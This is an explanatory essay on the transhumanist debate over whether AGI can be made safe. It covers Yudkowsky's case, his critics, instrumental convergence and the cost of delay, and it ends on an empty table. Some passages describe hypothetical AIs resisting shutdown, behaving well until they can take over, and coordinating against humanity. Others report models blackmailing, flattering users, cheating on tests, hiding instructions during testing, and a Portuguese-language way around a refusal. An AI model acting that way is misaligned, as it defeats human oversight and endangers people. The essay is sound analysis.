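# Can AGI Be Made Safe? The Debate among Transhumanists and Futurists

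## The question, the people and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across most tasks people can do. Since the 1990s, a small circle of transhumanists and futurists has argued over whether anyone can build it, and the more powerful machines that might follow, without ending humanity. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death, and many saw AI as the most powerful tool for doing so. Some now want governments to shut down its development, while others think delay is more dangerous.

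Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of this debate, took it up again on Zoom on 9 January 2026. Humanity+, an international transhumanist organisation, held the event. In her invitation of 22 December, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described the speakers as longtime friends with different views who would not be aiming for consensus. In a reminder posted on 7 January to Extropolis, an email group, she said there would also be some commentators. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil opened the event, which had no moderator.

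Vita-More convened the discussion under the name of the Human+ AI Project, whose web page describes Yudkowsky's position as an extreme one that treats speculation as prediction. Much of what is public about the exchange comes from Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on the edited video that came out later in January. Its writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", so his summaries of what Yudkowsky said come from an opponent, though a well-informed one.

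### The four speakers

All four were active in the late 1990s and early 2000s on the mailing list of the Extropians, the transhumanist circle that formed around More's writings from about 1990. The circle used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Extropians expected great advances in computing and medicine, and many hoped to live indefinitely.

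More is a philosopher who devised the proactionary principle, under which anyone who would restrict a technology must weigh the harm the restriction could do as seriously as the harm the technology could do. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, he recalled running the leading cryonics organisation for a decade (cryonics preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them). In the summer of 2025 he published two essays in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, on the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people would begin to transform the world. In January he concluded that going without AGI is itself a grave risk, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI could help.

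Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the AI researcher Nate Soares. He once promoted superintelligence enthusiastically. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list to pool the brains, money and influence of people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, and he named the Extropians list as its original parent. He has since concluded that a superintelligent machine built with present methods would kill everyone, and he wants a worldwide ban on building one.

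Sandberg has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm University. When he gave the podcast interview *Anders Sandberg on the Fermi Paradox, Transhumanism, and so much more* (Hear This Idea, 2021), he was a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. He takes the risk seriously and concludes that several layers of imperfect safeguards could keep it low. Vita-More, an artist and designer who wrote the *Transhumanist Arts Statement* in 1982, concludes that human judgment should develop alongside machine intelligence, a process she calls "cognitive co-evolution".

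The Extropians wanted to abolish ageing and upgrade the brain, and they believed in thinking machines when few others did. Anyone who expects a machine to be powerful enough to cure death has a reason to ask what harm it could do. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that much of the present argument about AI's dangers was already on the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. The two sides still want much the same future. In Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, a notice of a four-hour conversation, Yudkowsky and Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute have similar long-term goals but give opposite advice. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans superintelligence. Miller fears that a pause would make it more likely that a single AI ends up with power over everyone else, which he regards as the worst danger.

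### The terms

Peter Voss, the entrepreneur who introduced the January video, was among the people who developed the term AGI, according to the Human+ AI Project. The term is still vague. In *Human life in a post AGI world*, the economist Cowen accepts that very powerful AI is possible but doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept, because he sees a continuum rather than the threshold others see. If he is right, AGI will not arrive on a particular day, and any rule against crossing the threshold will need someone to decide where it is.

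Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Much of the debate about AGI is actually about superintelligence. A program with the abilities of a competent office worker could do harm, but it is hard to see how it could kill everybody. People fear what such a program might build or become. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. It might take days or decades, and people who expect different speeds tend to picture different dangers.

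Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or humanity intend. Control means keeping the ability to restrain, correct or shut down a system, whatever its goals. A benevolent machine that nobody could switch off would be aligned but not under control. A hostile machine could still be under control for as long as its safeguards held. Those safeguards are the weak point with a superintelligence, which would be better than the people guarding it at finding flaws in them.

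A black box is a system whose behaviour people can observe but whose inner workings its makers do not understand. The opposite is a white box, a machine whose reasoning its makers could follow step by step. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the standard example of a black box. Programmers write the procedure that trains the model on huge quantities of text, but they do not write the model's rules of thought. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and anybody with access can look at those numbers but cannot tell from them why the model gave one answer and not another. Yudkowsky's case relies heavily on this opacity. The Mindplex writer replies that people are black boxes to one another as well, and that perhaps every sufficiently complex system has to be one.

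An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes the popular picture of a superintelligence that breaks out of containment and destroys humanity, as in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's interview with Soares. It also includes a world in which everyone survives under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove, and Miller's worry about a single all-powerful AI is partly a worry of this kind. Ageing does not count, because the species survives even though every individual dies. When More's side speaks of the existential risk of *not* building AI, it is either using the term more loosely or claiming that humanity will fall to some other disaster that AGI could have prevented. The looser sense may still describe something terrible, but a reader who adds the two kinds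 of risk together has to decide how many individual deaths are as bad as the end of the species.

### What "safe" can mean

People who ask whether AGI can be safe sometimes take "safe" to mean guaranteed never to cause an existential catastrophe. It is hard to find anyone in the debate who promises that. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, an episode of his podcast Doom Debates, Shapira points listeners to an article in Berlinski's newsletter, according to which the problem of controlling AI has no solution. On this view, the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", which is not good enough when humanity is at stake. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has been arguing with Yudkowsky since the 1990s, agrees that nobody can know with certainty that AGI won't lead to extinction, but he thinks it is a long leap from there to "everybody dies". In *Why Yudkowsky is probably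 wrong*, Clark (2025), who was on a mailing list with both men, quotes this view from Goertzel's review of the book.

In most of engineering, "safe" means that the risk is tolerable. Bridges and aircraft sometimes fail, but people use them because the chance is small and the benefit is large. By this standard AGI is safe if catastrophe is unlikely enough, and somebody has to decide how unlikely that is. A person's "P(doom)" is their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two people with the same P(doom) can still disagree about what to do, because one will accept a risk that the other won't. The answer also depends on the period considered. If AI carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe every year, independently of other years, the chance over a century would be nearly one in ten, so a risk that seems tolerable for one year may seem reckless over several generations.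 The calculation should also include what the world would face without AGI, and More's argument about ageing is relevant here.

"Safe" can also describe a relationship in which AGI and people live together on terms both accept. The Mindplex report treats alignment as bilateral in this sense. It argues that AIs will find ways to free themselves if people treat them as slaves, so peaceful coexistence should rest on trade and mutual concessions, not on obedience or an off switch. This assumes that the machines will have some reason to keep their side of the bargain, either because they still need something from people or because they care about them.

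A guarantee of safety, a tolerable risk and a workable coexistence are different goals, but the speakers often shift between them. According to Mindplex, the other participants set a "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each layer of protection covers holes in the next, against Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. This suggests that he wanted a guarantee and they would accept a tolerable risk. But the title of his book is a claim about how probable the disaster is. Someone who thinks death is nearly certain can object without demanding perfection, and telling him that nothing in life is perfectly safe doesn't answer his objection. An answer would have to show that the layers make disaster much less likely, even against an opponent who can look for the holes.

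Something similar happened with the word "aligned". Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known one another for decades, and added, "We're not aligned." This is a fair remark about friendship, and the Mindplex writer takes it as evidence that people can live with some misalignment between minds. But Yudkowsky was asking about a different situation. None of the four friends could overpower the other three, let alone the rest of humanity, so their disagreements did little harm. The dispute is over whether differences between people and a superintelligence would be equally harmless.

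The speakers also had different machines in mind. Yudkowsky's claim, as Mindplex reports it, is about a superintelligence built with the opaque methods of today's language models. Others replied that language models are only tools for making the next kind of AI, which might be a white box that reasons like a scientist. Both could be right, since a later method could be sound even if present ones are hopeless. The practical question would then be which method produces superintelligence first.

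An older version of the question goes back to SL4, a mailing list that split off from the Extropians. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, the list's members argued over whether AGI was safe or dangerous by default, meaning without special care from its makers. Yudkowsky said it was dangerous. Someone can agree with him and still believe that special care would make AGI safe.

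### Five positions

Several of the best-known disputants were not on the call. Goertzel has argued in print against Yudkowsky's camp since at least 2010. In *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, the two debated in 2026 Goertzel's case for continuing to develop AGI in a decentralised way, so that no single company or state owns the result. The economist Robin Hanson, another old Extropian, goes further than most in his conversation with the Info-Tech Research Group, which considers why AI replacing humans might be part of civilisation's natural evolution. That could be an existential catastrophe under the definition above, though someone who thinks of the machines as descendants would see it as closer to a change of generation.

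Some people outside the transhumanist circle think the alarm is mistaken. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Reason*, calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it would need. Cowen, who doubts the concept of AGI, is close to this group, although he expects AI to be so powerful that people will have to rebuild all their institutions around it.

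The disagreement was still public in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The table sorts the disputants by their main conclusion, though some would fit in more than one row. Sandberg, for example, is a transhumanist who also wants the benefits, and More does not oppose safeguards.

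| Position | Best-known holders | What they would have the world do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make superintelligence safe with present methods | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares | Ban its development everywhere by treaty, and enforce the ban |
| Delay costs more than it saves | Max More, Mark Miller | Go on building, and count the costs of any restriction as seriously as the risks |
| People should grow together with AI, or accept it as a successor | Natasha Vita-More, Ray Kurzweil, Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson | Develop AI and adapt to it; Goertzel would spread it across many hands, and Hanson is open to machines taking over |
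| Imperfect safety can be enough | Anders Sandberg | Surround AI with many overlapping safeguards |
| The danger is exaggerated, or the question badly put | Neil Chilson, Tyler Cowen | Chilson: ask for evidence before acting on predictions of doom. Cowen: rebuild institutions for a world with powerful AI |

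## The case that nobody can make superintelligence safe with present methods

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title means that if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques, it will kill everybody. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, points out that the book also claims that humanity may well build one this way and should stop until it has better techniques. A reader can accept the claim in the title and still doubt that anyone will manage to build a superintelligence.

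The authors spread their argument over parables, analogies and a long story about a fictional AI. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, shares much of their alarm but complains that the reviewer had to reconstruct half of their case. There are also academic versions, such as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which sets out a related argument in six premises. The reconstruction here has five premises, each paired with a critic who rejects the argument at that point.

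1. Developers grow an AI by training it; they do not design it. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, accepts this but thinks it may count against the conclusion, because the systems grow on human writing.
2. Training does not fix what the system will want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer that developers do get what they train for.
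3. Nearly all the goals a system might end up with leave no place for people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power helps with most goals but sees no good argument that AIs would seek it to a catastrophic degree.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people to have AI defenders at least as smart as any AI attacker, according to Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, who analysed one of his interviews.
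5. Nobody can correct the first serious failure. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks an AI would probably try something terrible before it was strong enough to succeed, and that people would then quite likely shut it down.

### What training leaves behind

*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the argument, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compares designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. It adds that the network this algorithm produces has no separate circuit for bad behaviour that someone could remove, because the ability to plan around obstacles makes the system both useful and dangerous. If developers penalise the dangerous-looking thoughts they can see, they may only make such thoughts harder to detect.

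MIRI divides the task of giving an AI good goals into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal, and inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system. Thorstad collects examples of small-scale failures. One program, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. This is a failure of outer alignment, because the developers chose the wrong goal. Another program learned to open chests with keys but also picked up the habit of collecting keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the program learned something other than what the reward was correctly set up to teach.

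MIRI considers the inner problem more fundamental and illustrates it mainly with human evolution. Natural selection optimised only for passing on genes, but people evolved desires for other things, such as sugar and fat, rather than a desire to pass on their genes. Those desires served the purpose well enough until junk food was invented. MIRI expects training to produce AIs with similar stand-ins for what their makers wanted, and expects a sufficiently clever AI to find ways of satisfying the stand-ins that don't achieve what the makers wanted.

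Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu dispute the comparison between natural selection and AI training. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and are replying to critics who say their work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a modern AI, directly adjusts every number in the network, which to them looks more like the way a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will predictably come to think so too.

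This is a good objection to the evolution story, and the story's defenders concede part of it. MIRI agrees that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, though it thinks both find simple, barely adequate solutions first. Harms agrees that evolution works differently from training, and that the book's main text does not exhaustively explore whether the differences matter to the analogy. But the comparison with a child is also weak, because children start with a human brain and human feelings, and nobody knows how much of the result depends on those. Experiments on trained systems can show how closely an AI's goals will follow its training, at least for present kinds of systems, but neither analogy can.

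The critics' more practical hope is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 70% chance that this sort of training will prevent catastrophic misalignment without any special effort. Harms objects that it teaches an AI to tell its raters what they like to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. If slaveholders had done the rating, he says, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. He doesn't think even today's best-behaved chatbots are aligned. In his view, they seem friendly because they are too weak to do much damage when they go wrong.

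Collier has a different complaint about the emphasis on growing. Yudkowsky already expected AIs to have strange values in 2006, when he assumed programmers would write them by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would shift drastically as it improved itself. If that reason still holds, Collier says, it hardly matters how anyone builds the early systems, so the chapter on how today's AIs grow adds nothing. If growing does matter, she thinks it may help, because systems trained on human text absorb human values and ways of thinking.

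### The paperclip maximiser and instrumental convergence

Strange values would do little harm in a machine that never acted on them. The argument therefore depends on a superintelligence pursuing goals, though having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which has no desires in the human sense. If an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and the opponent can't persuade it to play less hard. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long and difficult projects in the real world must have some of this persistence, because such projects keep running into obstacles.

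The Argument's reviewer sees a hidden premise here, that a superintelligence would have long-term goals of its own, and says most of the intelligent disagreement is about it. Many people instead imagine a much better ChatGPT that would help cure cancer and invent cheap energy when asked, but would have no plans of its own. The reviewer doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares prove this impossible. But companies already sell AI "agents" that act by themselves, and are spending billions to improve them. Even if a superintelligence without long-term goals is possible, that would protect nobody if companies chose to build one that had such goals.

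The best-known illustration of what could happen if a superintelligence had goals is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. The owners of a factory build a superintelligence and give it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it runs the factory well. It could make more paperclips with more steel, machines and computing power, so it sets about getting them. It would make fewer if its owners switched it off or had it make staples instead, so it has a reason to prevent both. The owners would resist if they saw this coming, so it also has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Eventually it turns everything within reach into paperclips or paperclip machinery. That includes people, whom it doesn't hate but whose bodies contain useful atoms.

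The middle steps of the paperclip story would be the same with almost any other open-ended goal. This is called "instrumental convergence", which means that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. In MIRI's version, an AI is trying to move a ball up a hill. A person who stands in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is anyone who wants to give the AI a new goal or shut it down, because it would then stop working on moving the ball. The AI needs no instinct for self-preservation to resist being shut down, only the ability to work out that the ball is less likely to reach the top if it isn't there to push.

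MIRI fears a machine that pursues a goal nobody chose, one that might make no sense to a human observer. The paperclip story is misleading here, because the factory's owners give the machine exactly the goal they chose, and their mistake is to choose badly. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give a machine a goal of their choosing. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a machine with a goal nobody chose would be no more likely to fill the future with happy people than humans are to make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. They consider and reject several reasons it might spare people anyway, such as that people could be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets.

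Thorstad thinks that such arguments conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. A stronger claim is that many agents would actually pursue power. The arguments need the strongest claim, that these agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Some misalignment would also be trivial, such as a system placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

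He also tested a famous example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This result undermines the idea that an AI must take instructions in an idiotically literal way. It is weaker evidence against the book's argument, because MIRI fully expects a capable system to pass an ethics test but doubts that passing shows what the system would do once it had real power.

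The example of the bank robbery works because Thorstad has other values that outweigh money, which the paperclip maximiser lacks. Instrumental convergence is deadly in a system with no regard for people but may be harmless in one with a moderate amount, so the danger depends on which kind of system training is likely to produce. Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't settle this. But his own optimism depends on training having given the machine some regard for people, so his disagreement with MIRI is again about training.

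Some researchers have tried to support the claim mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain formal model, most reward functions favour keeping one's options open. An agent that has been shut down has no options left, so this looks like a proof that most agents would resist shutdown. Thorstad argues that this theorem doesn't establish power-seeking on a catastrophic scale either. In Shapira's interview *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, recorded after Turner left the company, Turner still shares many of the host's worries but believes that technical work on alignment is going better than expected.

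### Why a thousand AIs might act like one

More has asked why many AIs with different origins should all turn on people. One might expect some to side with humanity, or at least to be too busy with one another to bother. Yudkowsky replies that a thousand AIs with a thousand objectives, none friendly, would act like a single AI. They wouldn't need to share a goal or like each other to end up on the same side, because each would do better in a world where people couldn't switch it off and didn't take up land and energy.

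Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist that a single AI will come to dominate, and they describe the question as a hard call. Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quotes a passage from their book in which thousands of superhuman AIs around the world all wait for a calculated day when a change of strategy would succeed militarily.

Yudkowsky's reply depends on the words "none of them friendly". If a thousand developers each had a 99% chance of failing to make a friendly AI, and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be about one in 23,000. So he has to assume that they would fail together. This is plausible, because companies copy one another's methods and train on much the same text, and if the methods can't produce a friendly superintelligence, another thousand attempts won't help. More's question is strongest if the AIs have different origins, with designs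 and training that differ in important ways.

A few friendly AIs might not be strong enough to protect people from the rest, since attack may be easier than defence. Harms describes one power-hungry AI that holds humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill all organic life, even though the great majority of AIs are aligned. LeCun assumes that friendly AIs can protect people. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he says that each person's AI assistant will block manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. A filter makes sense against persuasion, which is his example, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for an engineered disease.

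### Winning, and learning from mistakes

The Argument's reviewer had doubts about most of the book but none about the claim that a superintelligence would win. The reviewer writes that a parent can always tell what happened when there is superglue on the floor and all over the five-year-old's hands. The child doesn't know enough to guess which clues will reveal what happened. People who plan to trap or trick a superintelligence would be in the child's position. They would also have to carry out their plan with perfect discipline, which governments and companies seldom manage.

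Collier is less sure, as she explained in a comment under Harms's reply to her review. She doesn't see why every superintelligence must be capable of taking over the world. Biotechnology plays a large part in the stories that Yudkowsky and Soares tell, and the biologists she has asked are very sceptical that anyone could do such work without long rounds of laboratory experiments. Even an AI that thinks faster than people would have to wait for cells to grow. She expects a wide range of AIs that surpass human experts but couldn't overthrow humanity single-handed, and she thinks what happens then will depend on how people respond.

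Whether such a range exists, and how long it lasts, also matters for the last premise. Yudkowsky and Soares call the greatest difficulty "the gap between before and after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals, but after it, the AI could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

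Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AIs will pass through a middle ground between helpless and all-powerful, where people will be able to watch for problems and fix them, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. They say Microsoft is already in that middle ground, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. They are encouraged by the record so far. Language models became far more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and OpenAI achieved this without any great theory of alignment, by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and patching it.

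Harms thinks practice on weak AIs is useful but doesn't give anyone a second attempt at a strong one. He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have discovered late. Humanity has learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but it would still have only one chance to deflect this asteroid. A failed takeover by a weaker AI would teach people something, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. An AI might also have no reason to attempt a takeover until it was that strong.

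The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Everybody agrees that a successful takeover would be final, and nearly everybody agrees that work on weaker systems teaches something. They dispute whether those lessons apply to stronger ones. Readers who defended the book against Collier cited one of its examples. Companies trained their models in English to refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine, and in 2024 users found that asking in Portuguese helped get around the refusal. The training had hidden the knowledge in English without removing it. Collier answers that many other safeguards have worked. Lessons are also more likely to apply if takeoff is slow, because each system is then only slightly better than the last.

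### The quarrel over evidence and certainty

The harshest criticism of the book is that it offers almost no evidence. In the chapter that explains why AIs would have alien goals, Barnett and colleagues counted some 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 about a made-up AI company, but found next to no research on real systems. They found six pieces of evidence in the book's online appendix, including an AI that resorted to blackmail, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and models that flattered their users or cheated on programming tasks. They say that all of this is human behaviour, and that if it is evidence of anything, it is that AIs take after people.

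They go further and call the theory unfalsifiable. When an AI behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign of alien drives, and when it behaves well, they say its training would have made it act nice whatever it wanted. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Collier makes the point more mildly, calling the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She cites Sydney, a jealous chatbot persona that the book uses as an example of alien growth. By the time of her review, 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and hostility like Sydney's had become very rare, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention that developers had found ways to suppress it.

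Defenders answer most of these objections by saying that the theory predicts a system will behave well until it is strong enough to do otherwise, so good behaviour by weak systems can't count against it. One commenter on the Mechanize essay argued that it is silly to demand empirical proof of a danger that, according to the theory, would not appear until systems are very capable. Another pointed out that an AI's drives don't have to be alien, since a single human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous enough.

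The second reply is better because it accepts the critics' evidence and still leaves a problem. The first is logically sound, but bad behaviour can't strongly support a theory that predicts good behaviour whether or not there is danger, and the appendix uses it that way. Still, the charge that the whole case lacks evidence is too broad. MIRI's *The Problem* cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model with secret instructions kept them hidden during testing and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie. Results like this bear on whether testers would notice if a superintelligence meant to kill everyone, though they don't show that it would.

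Collier would have accepted that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high, but her main objection is to the book's certainty that no current plan can work. She thinks this follows only if the first dangerous AI is radically different from those before it. In her review she wrote that the book's argument needed an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself, and that the book did nothing to defend one. Harms replied that the argument would hold even if progress were slow, and that the AI in the book's story was deliberately written as one that can't improve itself much. Collier then conceded that she had overstated the point about an explosion, but maintained that the story still needs a sudden change. In the story, an AI thinks for sixteen hours overnight and can then evade controls that had worked until then.

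Harms shares the book's pessimism, but says that his own comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. He thinks a layman who became equally pessimistic just from reading the book would be making a mistake, because no single book on such a controversial subject should make anyone that sure. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in. By Harms's reasoning, the book alone can't justify that figure to someone who hasn't spent time looking for solutions.

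Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of disaster at 2.6%. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that people shut the AIs down after a near miss, and 20% that AIs couldn't defeat humanity even then. Disaster happens only if none of these outcomes occurs, so he multiplies the remaining probabilities, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8.

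Harms calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", a name Yudkowsky invented. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. The steps also affect one another. If ordinary training failed to align an AI, that would suggest that the problem is hard and that the better methods are less likely to work. If the two 70% figures fall to 30% and the others stay the same, the result rises from 2.6% to about 14%. The five steps also leave out some routes to disaster, such as a person using an obedient superintelligence to kill, which Bentham's Bulldog counts separately, at 8%. His own estimate is low, but he still calls a risk of that size insane and urges readers to work on alignment.

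Yudkowsky remains at the pessimistic end of the debate. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, at a conference on alignment. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors", and that Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's remark is partly about institutions, and on this view a more careful civilisation might succeed. He had written in April 2022 that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem, "or even try very hard", in a post that *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

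### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, doesn't think a more careful civilisation could make superintelligence safe either. MIRI expects that safe ways of building one exist in principle, but it sees no realistic hope of finding them soon. Yampolskiy says that no method can guarantee permanent control of such a machine, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

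Koçak and colleagues reconstructed Yampolskiy's argument from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. In their reconstruction, guaranteeing safety permanently would require people to write the most complex software ever made with no bugs, then keep it that way for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done that with complex software, a step Yampolskiy left unspoken and the researchers supplied. Meanwhile, the system would keep learning, rewrite itself and interact with malicious people. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, can approach certainty but never reach it. A program that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where the proof would not cover them. Companies can recover from ordinary security failures, but a safety failure in a superintelligent system could cause human extinction.

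Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion is too strong. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, but nobody has found a law of nature that rules out control of a superintelligence. Without the comparison, his argument is only that people can never be certain a superintelligence is safe, which hardly anyone in the debate disputes. Software can have many bugs and still never do anything catastrophic. Yampolskiy would be right that safety isn't guaranteed even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, a risk few people would worry about.

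Yampolskiy's case is stronger where it relies on the word "permanent", because small yearly risks add up. Harms gives the example of a 1% risk each year, which comes to 63% over a century, but he offers it as a warning against this kind of calculation, since nobody has any real basis for estimating the risk in 2093. The calculation also assumes that the risk never falls. If it began at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2% however long humanity lasted. So Yampolskiy must also assume that the yearly risk won't shrink fast enough to keep the total low. He expects the systems to keep becoming more capable, which supports that assumption, but someone who expects safety engineering to improve faster, or an aligned superintelligence to guard against dangerous successors, has a reason to reject it.

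Yampolskiy's claim is about control, not alignment. Hoping for a benevolent machine doesn't answer his argument, because people would also want a guarantee of benevolence and would have the same trouble proving it. But if the machine turned out to be benevolent, losing control of it would not by itself be a catastrophe.

The two men's arguments also imply different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that could end once somebody knows how to align a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky hopes that people with enhanced intelligence might work out how. If Yampolskiy is right and the risk he describes is too high to accept, no later discovery would make it safe to lift the ban.

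## The case that delay costs more than it saves

A permanent ban on superintelligence would protect people from it, but would also deprive them of any benefits it could have brought. Max More thinks this loss would be enormous, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI may be the best chance of stopping it in time to save them. On this view, people die every year whom AGI might have saved, though few would think to blame those deaths on AI policy.

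### The proactionary principle

More's proactionary principle is an alternative to the precautionary principle, which in its strict form requires whoever wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe before anyone may use it. A regulator who follows the strict form will count the patients a new drug harms but may never count those who die waiting for it, whereas More would count both. *Strategic Philosopher*, a page on More's website, presents the proactionary principle as a way of balancing risk, progress and individual rights in public policy. According to a speaker's biography in Metanexus' *Transdisciplinarity and the Unity of Knowledge*, he developed it because he feared that technology was racing far ahead of people's usual ways of thinking about the future.

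The principle requires weighing the harms of both building AGI and delaying it, but it doesn't settle whether to build it. Someone who is nearly sure that AGI would kill everyone could weigh both carefully and still support a ban. So More also needs to show that waiting would do the greater harm. His argument about ageing doesn't depend on his warning that a ban would take authoritarian rule to enforce, or on his doubts about language models.

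More made the argument in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood replied in *The rise of AI* (2023) that the essay implied humanity had only two choices, and More disputed that framing in a comment under the reply. By January 2026, according to Mindplex's paraphrase, More was describing death from ageing as the extinction of every living person.

More has never expected AGI to transform everything overnight. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as expecting "a Surge which might trail off", or a series of surges. The titles of his 2025 essays, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*, reflect the same view. He thinks economic, social and psychological obstacles will slow the transition. Even if a cure for ageing came twenty years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year would still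 delay the cure by a year. Slow progress weakens his case against delay mainly by giving ordinary medicine more time to find a cure first.

### The break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's population, which the United Nations puts at about 8.3 billion. If AGI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in up to 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 83 million expected deaths. If only people now alive are counted, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For example, if the risk were 10%, a year of safety research would have to bring it below about 9.25% to justify the delay.

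The exact threshold is a little lower, because AGI can save people from ageing only if it doesn't kill them. If the chance of extinction is 50%, half the deaths during the delay would have happened anyway, and the threshold falls to about 0.38 points.

The threshold also falls if AGI might not cure ageing, to about *q* × 0.75, where *q* is the probability that it would. It falls much further if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a year's delay would barely affect them.

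| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
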